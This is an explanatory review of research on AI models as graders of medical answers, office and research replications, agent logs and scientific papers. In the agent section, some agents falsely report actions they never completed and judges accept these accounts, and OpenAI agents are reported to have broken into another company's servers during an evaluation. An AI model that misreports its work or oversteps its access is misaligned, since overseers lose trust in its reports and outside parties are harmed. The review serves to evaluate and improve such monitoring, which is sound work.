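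The rubrics were much better at detecting some errors than others. On HealthBench, the score fell in 73% of cases when the altered answer told a patient who needed urgent care to wait. It fell in only 20% when the answer gave a wrong dose and in 16% when it gave a wrong threshold, such as the blood pressure at which to start treatment. Every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or threshold thought it could change the patient's care. Physicians who write a rubric can easily foresee that an answer might misjudge urgency, but they can't list every number it might get wrong.

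These results have the usual limitation of planted errors, which may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

A rubric may also ask for things that a good answer doesn't need. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the ClinConsensus cases, and other physicians found that these answers met 34% of the criteria. AI models' answers to a different sample of cases met over half. The models may have given better advice, but a list of 30 criteria also favours a long answer that mentions everything over the short one that a busy doctor would write.

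### Adding facts to the rubric or checking them separately

Graders detect more errors and depend less on their own knowledge when the rubric states specific facts. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 490 pairs of answers to medical research questions, with one correct and one false answer in each pair. The table shows how often the grader preferred the correct answer, counting a tie as half.

| Grader | General rubric | Rubric with specific facts |
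|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 58% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 83% |

A grader using the general rubric has to judge, for instance, whether the answer is medically accurate, so it has to know the facts itself. The specific rubric works much like the reference answers in Krumdick and colleagues' tests, so the weaker model grades nearly as well as the stronger one. However, the specific rubrics had an unusual advantage here because the researchers wrote them using the research summaries that the correct answers came from.

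Adding criteria for known types of error also helps. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion about invented evidence, the grader caught 91% of the invented studies. But it also flagged many real studies as invented, particularly those published after the grader's training data ended.

The researchers also tried checking each claim in an answer by web search. They used 380 pairs in which the rubric had given the same score to the original answer and to a version with a planted error. The method flagged the planted error in about 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong, so the false-alarm rate may be lower than 55%. Even so, a person would have to check more than half of the original answers.

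Zhao and colleagues reduced false alarms by counting a claim as an error only when two models with web search, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both judged it incorrect. They report a false-positive rate of 5.8% and a false-negative rate of 3.2% against a manual review of 100 answers. The check proved useful because o3, which had the highest rubric score in PanCanBench (82.3%), made factual errors more often than OpenAI's other models in the test.

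Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a model could write the rubrics. GPT-5 received the same guidelines and sample answers as the oncology fellows. Its rubrics led to a similar ranking of the models but to scores that were 17.9 points higher on average, which suggests that they left out some of the harder requirements.

### How far three strong graders disagree

Farrow and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, grade the same 2,039 pairs of HealthBench answers. The error had the same effect on all three models' scores (lowering them, raising them or leaving them unchanged) in only 37.7% of pairs. If each model's results had been random but in the same proportions, all three would have matched on about 18% of pairs.

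Yet any two of the graders agreed on 85% to 90% of the verdicts on single criteria. They agreed less often on whether the error changed the score, because a score stays the same only if the grader gives matching verdicts on nearly every criterion for both versions of the answer. With about 12 criteria per pair, if 3% of a grader's verdicts changed at random between versions, about 31% of pairs would have at least one different verdict. In most disagreements about the score, one grader reported no change and the other a rise or fall. In the other 13% to 20%, the error lowered the score under one grader and raised it under the other.

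These small inconsistencies have little effect on an average over hundreds of answers. When GPT-4.1 graded a similar set of pairs twice, the overall percentages barely moved, although the result changed for 13% of the pairs. But a single run isn't reliable enough for deciding whether a revised answer is better than the previous version.

The graders also agreed better on criteria written for a single question (88% to 91%) than on general ones (71% to 82%). OpenAI's original check covered only general criteria, so it probably understates how well models apply question-specific ones, which made up 87% of the criteria in this sample.

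### Office work and research replications

Outside medicine, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The tasks took experts seven hours on average. Experts from the same occupation compared finished work without being told who or what had produced it. On the 220 tasks OpenAI released, an automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

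That is close to the rate at which humans agree with each other, but that rate is again low, since guessing would give about 50% if ties are rare. The result is also weak evidence about off-the-shelf models, because OpenAI trained the grader for this task. It doesn't test rubric marking either, since the grader compares whole pieces of work. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading, and the automatic grader covers only some of the 220 tasks.

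*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how well off-the-shelf models mark work against rubrics. The work came from AI systems that had to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing and running their own code. The researchers wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its authors. Each rubric is a tree that splits a broad aim, such as reproducing the paper's main results, into smaller and smaller requirements. The smallest requirements, 8,316 across all the rubrics, are each specific enough for an expert to check within 15 minutes. The grader passes or fails each of these, and a program calculates weighted averages up the tree to reach a final score.

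An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt in this way, so Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a set of attempts that human experts had already graded, to find out which models could replace the experts. The grading model receives the paper, the rubric, one requirement and the ten files it considers most relevant.

| Grader | Macro F1 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | – |
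| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |

The larger o1 scored 0.84, only slightly better than o3-mini, which became the standard grader. The three models that reason before answering did clearly better than the two that don't, but written reasoning made Qwen3.8-27B slightly worse at applying the medical rubrics. Checking whether several files of code carry out an experiment correctly probably requires more reasoning than checking whether a medical answer mentions an ambulance.

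PaperBench also shows that shortening a rubric to save money can make it less useful. A cheaper version, Code-Dev, keeps only the requirements about whether the code looks correct, without running it, which reduces the cost of grading to about $10 per attempt. But o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so code that scores well on Code-Dev often fails to reproduce the results. Later researchers have still used Code-Dev with o3-mini as the grader, as in *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025). Their scores mainly measure whether an AI system can write plausible code for an experiment, which is easier than reproducing the experiment's results.

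## Judging records of what AI agents did

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as clicking through web pages or running commands on a computer. The log of a run usually shows each action, the agent's stated reason for it and what appeared on the screen afterwards. A judge reading the log may have to decide whether the agent reached its goal, whether it did any harm and at which step it went wrong.

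A program can sometimes check the result of an agent's work. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to compare simulated phone apps before and after a run, and a model to judge how the agent behaved in between. The result alone doesn't show how the agent got there. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI agents that broke into another company's servers during an evaluation.

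Logs are hard to judge partly because they are long. A run in OSWorld-Pro can contain hundreds of screenshots, and Claude, Gemini and the open models tested couldn't take a whole run in one request. Many judges therefore get a shortened log without pictures and have to rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

An agent's account of what it did can be wrong. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one in the first row but wrote that it had the right one, and the judge, GPT-4o, agreed. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this too. A third had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the basket. It told the user only that it had found the cereal, yet the judge wrote that the agent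 had bought it.

### Success, repetition and side effects on the web

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 runs by four agents on tasks such as online shopping and IT administration. Six experts on web agents recorded whether the agent in each run succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. None of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested reached 70% precision on success, so more than three in ten of the runs that each judge passed had failed. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%, and a recall of 83.1%.

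The fixed rules normally used to score these web tasks had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. For example, a rule with the expected answer "Acadia National Park" rejected a full sentence naming that park. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the experts found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 55.1% of its runs. The rate was 64.1% according to the GPT-4o judge and 30.8% according to the rules.

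*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer judges on 292 of these runs, 92 of which were successful. The table shows precision and recall for success and F1 for repetition and side effects.

| Judge | Success: precision | Success: recall | Repetition: F1 | Side effects: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 83.6% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 87.5% | 29.3% |
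| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 88.6% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 89.6% | 30.0% |

These judges are too strict about success, whereas the 2025 judges were too generous. The percentages imply that Opus 5.5 passed 56 runs, 50 of them correctly, and failed the other 42 successful runs. Its verdicts would put the agents' success rate at 19%, when it was 32%.

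One likely reason is that the judges saw no screenshots, although 92 of the runs came from tasks that require looking at images. Subramanian also cut each of the agent's stated reasons to 400 characters and the text of the final page to 12,000. A judge may reasonably withhold a pass if it can't find proof of success.

Another reason is that the study counted a run as a pass only if the judge gave it more than a 50% probability of success. Opus 5.5 gave a successful run a higher probability than a failed one 93% of the time, so a lower cut-off would probably recover many of the missed successes, with some loss of precision. Choosing the cut-off requires some labelled runs.

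With the cut-off at 50%, the judges agree with experts less than experts agree with each other. Based on the published figures, κ against the experts is about 0.61 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and about 0.57 for Opus 5.5. When a second expert labelled one agent's WebArena runs for AgentRewardBench, the two experts agreed on success 89.3% of the time, a κ of roughly 0.78. The two comparisons don't cover the same runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

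The judges detected repetition well but side effects badly. Repetition is visible in the list of actions, but to detect a side effect, the judge has to work out which actions the task required and what the others may have changed. Experts may also disagree more about side effects than about success, because the 89.3% agreement figure covers only success.

However, only 19 of the 292 runs had a side effect. If a judge caught 10 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 75%. The differences between the four judges in the last column are therefore meaningless, since for a judge that flags about 20 runs, one more correct flag raises F1 by 5 points. The sample does show that all four were far from reliable, though better than a judge that flagged every run, which would have an F1 of 12%.

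Older judges may have been unable to detect side effects at all. In Lù and colleagues' tests, between 6.5% and 7.2% of the runs GPT-4o mini flagged for side effects actually had them, depending on what the model was shown. If side effects were as common in the full test set as in the later sample (6.5%), flagging runs at random would have achieved about the same precision.

Researchers can get around the shortage of examples by planting faults. *BabelJudge* (2026) damages a correct run in one of nine ways, such as making the agent call a tool that doesn't exist or give a tool the wrong values, then tests whether the judge prefers the original. *trajectory-judge* (2026) also uses runs whose labels are correct by construction, so if a judge flags a clean run, it is known to be a false alarm.

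### Planned tool calls, with and without the correct sequence

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler case in which the judge sees only the tool calls an agent plans to make. They generated 3,808 office workflows, such as handling an IT request, and worded the request for each one at three levels of difficulty. Five models planned the calls. Six general-purpose judges then marked every plan 0, ½ or 1 on four aspects: the choice of tools, the inputs to each tool, the order of the calls and whether the plan covered the whole request.

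A program marked the same aspects by comparing the plan with a correct sequence. The benchmark's "alignment" is 100% minus the average gap between the judge's marks and the program's. If the program gives a plan 0.75 for coverage and the judge gives it 1, the alignment on that aspect is 75%. The table shows the lowest and highest alignment among the six judges on the hardest requests.

| Model that wrote the plans | Judge had no reference | Judge had the correct sequence |
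|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 69.0–73.3% | 73.4–77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9–79.0% | 78.7–84.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4–81.2% | 77.6–81.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.1–81.7% | 78.1–84.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3–84.6% | 82.2–87.5% |

The ceiling of 77% to 82% that Verma and colleagues report for all the judges without a reference may mostly reflect the quality of the plans. They conclude that a more capable judge can't overcome it, but in the table the figure depends much more on who wrote the plans than on who judged them. A judge that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment exactly equal to the average mark the program gave the plans. The judges may have come close to doing this, because the prompt without a reference told them to give full marks by default, and any two of them gave the same mark 92.6% of the time.

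Another prompt, with half marks as the default, raised alignment by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest planners but by at most 1 point for the other three. The default therefore can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the judges detected few of the faults in the better plans.

Supplying the correct sequence improved some judges' alignment and reduced others'. Across all levels of difficulty, it lowered alignment by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues suggest that these two follow the reference too closely and penalise plans that would work equally well in a different order. A further test doesn't fit that explanation well. They gave Gemini the correct sequence for an unrelated task, and on requests of medium difficulty its alignment was 86.4% with either sequence and 92.1% with none. If Gemini had been following the reference, an irrelevant one should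 have lowered its alignment much more. Just having a reference in the prompt may have made it stricter.

How the judge was asked for marks mattered more than other settings. When Qwen3 32B judged Llama 3.3 70B's plans with the correct sequence, a rubric with a separate mark for each aspect raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. With another judge and planner, the rubric raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones. Letting QwQ 32B reason before answering changed its results by at most 0.3 points.

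All these figures measure agreement with an imperfect program. A person who checked 120 of the hard plans agreed with 92.7% of the program's marks overall but only 82.5% of its marks on tool inputs, partly because the program penalised harmless extra inputs.

### Step-by-step judgments of computer use

OSWorld-Pro tests judges on complete runs with screenshots. Its 305 desktop tasks contain 2,814 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. For each step of a run, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. A reviewer independently labelled the same runs, which provides a human ceiling for the judges' performance.

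The judges were three sizes of GPT-5.6, from Sol (the largest) to Luna. The table shows their macro F1 at the highest reasoning setting.

| Question about each step | Humans | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 97.7 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 62.0 | 58.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 93.3 |

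The models did nearly as well as people at deciding what the agent was working on and when it had finished. The completion scores are somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues scored each question only where the judge had answered the previous one correctly. But Sol also got the final status of 94.1% of all subgoals right, against 95.6% for humans, which shows that it can recognise completion. Luna managed 91.2% at about a sixteenth of the cost.

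Judging feasibility was much harder. Sol scored 61.9, not much better than the 46 or so that a judge would get by calling every subgoal feasible. A menu option may seem not to exist until the agent opens the right submenu, so the judge has to decide whether the agent missed something or the task is impossible. The annotators marked 15.3% of subgoals as infeasible, while Sol marked only 5.1%. More reasoning made this worse. With reasoning switched off, Sol marked 9.7% as infeasible and scored 67.5.

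Whether a step makes progress can also be a matter of opinion. If an agent adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug, a judge could reasonably answer yes or no. But the human labellers agreed with each other far more than the models agreed with them, so ambiguity can't explain most of the gap.

When used to judge why an agent failed, Sol can usually identify the subgoal at which the run stopped, but it is much less reliable at telling whether the agent made a mistake there or had been asked to do something impossible.

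### Why some studies report near-human agreement

Some recent studies report much better results. In *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents investigated copies of hacked servers and wrote reports on what had happened and how to repair the damage. Three frontier models marked the reports against 280 checkpoints written by security experts. On a random sample of 60 checkpoints, each marked for ten agents' runs, the models' marks agreed with a security expert's at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.94.

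This is a good result, but the judges had a much easier task than those in AgentRewardBench. They read the agents' finished reports rather than the logs of the investigations, and each checkpoint described the evidence a good report should contain. As with the medical rubrics, they mainly had to look for something specific in a text.

The figure also calls for some caution because only one expert marked the sample, so there is no measure of how often experts agree with each other. The study's final scores average the three judges' marks, and any two judges gave exactly the same mark only 72% to 75% of the time. Wang and colleagues add that 98% of the marks were within one point of the expert's, which is not a demanding standard on scales that run from 0 to 2 or 0 to 3.

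*iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents that must respect a user's preferences, also judges each run by separate criteria. On 100 runs, the judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the criteria (κ = 0.89) and on whether the whole task succeeded in 97% of runs (κ = 0.94). Only one person annotated each run, so again the study can't show how well two people would agree.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, because the same judges answered different questions about coding agents. The researchers had three people label each of 200 cases and compared the majority label with the verdicts of Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models agreed strongly with people about which files the agent had read, whether it had left its environment intact and whether it had used up resources. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions.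 According to the paper, this is because the judge must follow all the agent's actions from start to finish and work out their combined effect.

The scope of the question therefore explains much of the difference between studies, but a narrow question isn't always easy. The best judges in *OSWorld-Pro* did badly on "Is this subgoal feasible?", which needs only a yes or no. Judges seem to do well when part of the record shows the answer, such as a sentence in a report or a screen showing the finished document. They do badly when they have to infer what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, or which of its actions were unnecessary.

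Someone who wants a judge to look for harm can replace a general question about side effects with specific ones, such as whether the agent deleted a file outside its project folder or sent a message nobody asked for. This should make the verdicts more reliable, but as with any rubric, the questions cover only the harms their writer thought of.

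## Criticism of scientific papers, rated by experts and tested with planted errors

Before publishing a paper, a journal usually asks a few other scientists to review it and list its faults. A model can write such a review, but the task is more open than most of those covered so far, because the reviewer has no reference answer or list of specific facts to look for. It has to decide what is worth checking.

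Many earlier studies only tested whether a model recommended the same papers for acceptance as human reviewers did. That is a weak test because human decisions are inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. Two reviewers can also make the same recommendation for different reasons.

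Newer studies look at individual criticisms instead. In some, experts rate each criticism, which measures the model's precision. These studies can't measure recall, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real paper. Other studies measure recall by planting errors in papers, but this doesn't show whether the model's other criticisms are correct.

### Experts rate 2,960 criticisms

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own fields. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, which had published the human reviews. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the manuscripts as first submitted. The models could open the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. All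 the papers had been published by then, so the models may have seen some of the final versions or reviews in training.

The experts rated each criticism in up to three steps. They first decided whether its main point was correct and clearly stated, and were told to reject it if they had any doubt. If it was correct, they rated it as significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism counted as fully useful if it was correct, significant and well supported.

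Each expert also picked the best and worst human review of the paper. In the table, the first and third columns are averages over papers. The second and fourth come from the totals, which count a criticism twice if two experts rated it.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significant, of the correct ones | Fully useful | Number fully useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 53% | 48.2% | 544 of 1,139 |
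| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 38% | 36.2% | 244 of 833 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 68% | 60.0% | 259 of 442 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 65% | 53.1% | 260 of 475 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 66% | 50.2% | 236 of 460 |

All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but more of their correct criticisms were significant. GPT-5.2 had a clearly higher share of fully useful criticisms than the human. The other two models' shares were too close to the human's to tell which was higher.

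The comparison is less favourable to the models than it looks because they could make at most five criticisms per paper. Their prompt told them to raise only significant issues, put the most important first and write fewer than five if there weren't enough. The human reviewers had no such limit, and journals expect them to point out small mistakes too. The cap probably raises the models' percentages, since a reviewer who lists only the most important faults will include fewer trivial ones, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter standard for the models.

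The last column shows the effect of the cap. The top-rated human reviewers made about twice as many fully useful criticisms as GPT-5.2, and the lowest-rated made nearly as many. The best human review would therefore be more useful to an author who wants to fix everything, though an editor short of time might prefer GPT-5.2's. When the experts compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human one in 48.6% of cases, and the other two models' in just over 30%.

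The experts could tell which reviews came from models, which may have affected their ratings. The models also had to support each criticism with quotations and comments, while most human reviewers just wrote a paragraph. This difference in format may explain why the experts rated the evidence for GPT-5.2's and Opus 4.5's criticisms slightly higher than the evidence for the top-rated human's. However, the same expert who rated the criticisms also chose the top-rated human, so any generosity toward that reviewer would raise the human's scores.

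### How well the experts agreed

For 27 of the papers, a second expert independently rated all 908 criticisms. The two experts agreed on correctness for 85.8% of criticisms, on significance for 59.9% and on evidence for 88.0%, but the κ values are only 0.28, 0.31 and 0.12. Kim and colleagues prefer AC1, which is 0.82 for correctness and which Zec and colleagues recommend for such lopsided ratings.

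The low κ is informative here, as it was for the medical trials in Zec's study, because the experts often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. Both experts called 743 criticisms correct and 36 wrong, and they disagreed on the other 129. When one expert called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. The share of wrong criticisms is therefore 4% if both experts must reject a criticism, or 18% if one rejection is enough.

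The experts agreed more about whether the models' criticisms were correct (κ = 0.47) than about whether the human ones were (κ = 0.12). These figures imply that both experts rejected about 25 of the models' 340 criticisms (7%), but only about 11 of the 568 human ones (2%). So the models seem to make clear mistakes about three or four times as often as human reviewers in general, although in the table they look only slightly less accurate than good human reviewers. Many of the human criticisms that only one expert rejected were probably matters of opinion.

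### Where models and people find different faults

To measure overlap, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 decide whether pairs of criticisms from different reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper. They then corrected the totals for GPT-5.4's known error rate. About 21% of the pairs from two models matched, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two humans.

This sevenfold difference is partly due to the models' shorter reviews. A model made about four criticisms per paper, so at a match rate of 21%, each criticism had about 0.9 matches in another model's review. A human made about nine, so at 3%, each criticism had about 0.3 matches in another human's review. By this rough calculation, models repeat each other about three times as much as people do. Even that may be too high, because two people might overlap more if they could list only their five most important points.

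Adding one model to a panel of reviewers adds about as much variety as adding another person. One model's review covered about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and a second human's covered 26%. All three models together covered only 46%, although they commented on 83% of the parts of the papers that the human reviewers commented on. About a quarter of the models' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and experts considered 82% of those correct. An editor could therefore gain some valid criticisms by adding one model to the human reviewers, but would lose many by replacing all the humans with models.

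A similar division appears with students' work. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. The projects fitted models of hidden processes, such as the spread of a disease, to data. About five students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked and combined their comments. The researchers set up four versions of the reviewing agent, one with no special instructions and three with guidance on this type of analysis. Each version could raise at most 15 points, so that it could not match the human reviewers simply by listing everything.

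On average, the four versions raised between 32% and 36% of the issues in the human reviews, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the guidance changed what they looked for. Agents with a checklist of good statistical practice often pointed out missing comparisons with simpler models, while the agent without one found more programming errors. In one project, only the agent without guidance noticed that the students had changed their model but never rebuilt it, so the program almost certainly kept running the old version.

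All four versions of the agent found some serious bugs that the human reviewers had missed. For example, one disease model calculated the number of people losing immunity from the number infected instead of the number recovered. Two versions also found that the program never removed these people from the recovered group. One of the other two proposed an incorrect fix, so an agent that finds a bug can't necessarily fix it.

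The human reviewers raised 271 issues that none of the agents did. Over half concerned the interpretation of statistical results or the report's argument, such as a conclusion that didn't follow from the evidence. Another 22% were about presentation, including graphs with reversed time axes. The agents could run code and check calculations, but they seldom questioned whether the analysis made sense as a whole.

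We can't tell from this study how often the agents were right. Most of them made about 12 points per project that weren't in the human review, and Lee and colleagues verified only selected examples of these. Models also matched the points between reviews. The researchers checked matches by hand and judged 75% clearly correct, 7.4% incorrect, and the rest debatable.

### Recurring weaknesses

The scientists in the *Nature* study also wrote comments on the reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of the scientists' complaints about the models into 16 types, and five of these types made up nearly three quarters of the complaints.

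| Weakness | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Ignoring what is normal in the field | 54 |
| Demands that are too harsh or beyond the paper's scope | 46 |
| Calling something missing when the paper contains it | 37 |
| Repeating the other models' points | 28 |
| Vague or wordy comments with no clear request | 24 |

GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. An expert replied that experiments at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep this material internal and aren't expected to release it. The criticism was accurate and would have been reasonable in some other fields, but it was no use to these authors.

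In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for not correcting for a known bias in climate models, but the paper's methods section described the correction and gave an equation for it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the agents lose such details when they have too much material to hold at once and have to summarise it. Authors can easily refute a mistake like this, but an editor who hasn't read the paper closely might believe it.

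The experts praised the models mostly for laborious checking. Of 132 comments on strengths, 45 were about statistics and methods, and 28 were about reading the submitted code. One expert was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared the equations in a paper with the paper's code, a check the expert doesn't regularly do because it takes too long.

### PeerReview Bench and its automatic scorer

The expert ratings took 469 hours, too long to repeat for every new model. Kim and colleagues therefore built PeerReview Bench, an automatic test based on 78 of the papers. Recall is the share of fully useful human criticisms that the tested model also makes. Precision is the share of the tested model's criticisms that another model considers fully useful. F1 combines the two.

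Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest F1 of the 12 models tested, at 50.9, followed by Opus 4.7 at 50.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 48.5. Newer models weren't consistently better. GPT-5.4 scored 41.4, compared with 47.4 for GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 22.6, compared with 44.1 for Gemini 3.0 Pro.

These scores are low partly because the models could make only five criticisms, while the papers have ten reference criticisms on average. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 make up to 15, its recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3% and its F1 from 41.4 to 58.6. Recall also doesn't count valid faults that the human reviewers overlooked, so the low scores don't mean that half of what the models write is wrong.

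The precision scores are a bigger problem. We can compare three models' scores with the experts' ratings, although the models wrote new reviews for the benchmark.

| Model | Fully useful, according to experts | Fully useful, according to the scorer | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1 |

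The scorer put GPT-5.2's precision 29 points higher than the experts did, but Gemini's only 3 points higher. With the experts' precision figures, the F1 scores would be about 42, 45 and 43, which puts Gemini slightly ahead of GPT-5.2. The benchmark therefore can't reliably rank models that score within a few points of each other.

One likely cause is the scorer's prompt. The experts were told to reject a criticism if any part of it was doubtful, but the scorer is told to accept it if the main point holds, and to treat anything that would really improve the paper as significant.

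Kim and colleagues justify using a model as the scorer by its agreement with the experts. On correctness, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with one expert 87.9% of the time, slightly more than the second expert did. But a scorer that accepted every criticism would have agreed with an expert about 89% of the time, because the experts accepted most of them. GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 criticisms that both experts had called wrong, 10 of them written by models, often because they used precise technical language. It also rejected 41 that both experts had accepted, mostly loosely written ones from human reviewers. A scorer that makes these errors will favour reviews written by models.

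According to the benchmark's description, two experts rated each reference criticism fully useful, but only 27 of the papers had a second expert.

### One hundred errors in psychology papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured recall by planting ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors covered statistics, measurement, causal claims and other areas. Models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting information readers need. In one paper, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated.

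Litvak gave the altered papers to several general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, between March and June 2026. The table shows some of the results. The last column is the total number of comments divided by the number of planted errors caught.

| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
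| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

GPT-5.5 caught the most errors but made 51 comments per paper. It caught 19 more errors than Opus 4.8 and made 285 more comments, or 15 extra comments for each additional error. An author might accept that many comments before submitting a paper, but few editors would read them all for every manuscript.

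The original papers had faults of their own, so the number of comments per planted error doesn't give a false-alarm rate. GPT-5.5's precision could be anywhere from about 14%, if every comment that didn't identify a planted error was wrong, to 100%, if all of them were right. Litvak didn't check those comments, but says that these models do report errors that don't exist. Without that check, we can't tell whether GPT-5.5 is a better reviewer than Opus 4.8 or just less selective.

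The count of errors caught is also uncertain because a model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak spot-checked only a few of its decisions. If the model sometimes accepts a vague comment as a match, a system that makes 70 comments per paper has far more chances to benefit than one that makes 12. Litvak also didn't check every one of the 100 planted errors by hand. Differences of a few errors between systems are too small to matter.

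The general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100 errors, and adding the commercial services raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times didn't help, so the gain came from using different models. Still, the systems missed many of the same errors. If GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Refine.ink had missed errors independently, those four alone would have missed only about two, but all the systems together missed seven. Finding all 93 would also require reading every system's comments. The 11 set-ups that Litvak lists made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, though many must be duplicates.

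All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. From one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (a public plan made before collecting the data) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Without this information, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only those that worked. A careful reviewer might well ask about this, but many sound papers lack such a statement, so it is debatable whether omitting it is an error.

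Omissions are hard to detect because the reviewer has to know what a paper of that kind should contain. Models also complain about missing information that is in the paper, so telling them to look harder for omissions could easily produce more false alarms.

### Larger tests in other fields

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including economics, genomics and particle physics. They tested the strongest models on 24 of the papers. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors with a single prompt and 71.6% with OpenAIReview, an open-source program developed at the University of Chicago. The program has the model check one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the definitions and claims so far.

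| Type of error | GPT-5.5, single prompt | GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claims | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small changes to equations or numbers | 45.8% | 47.3% |

The program helped most with errors in the text, which a reader may notice only by comparing distant parts of the paper. It barely helped with altered signs, indices and numbers. GPT-5.5 missed over half of those with or without the program.

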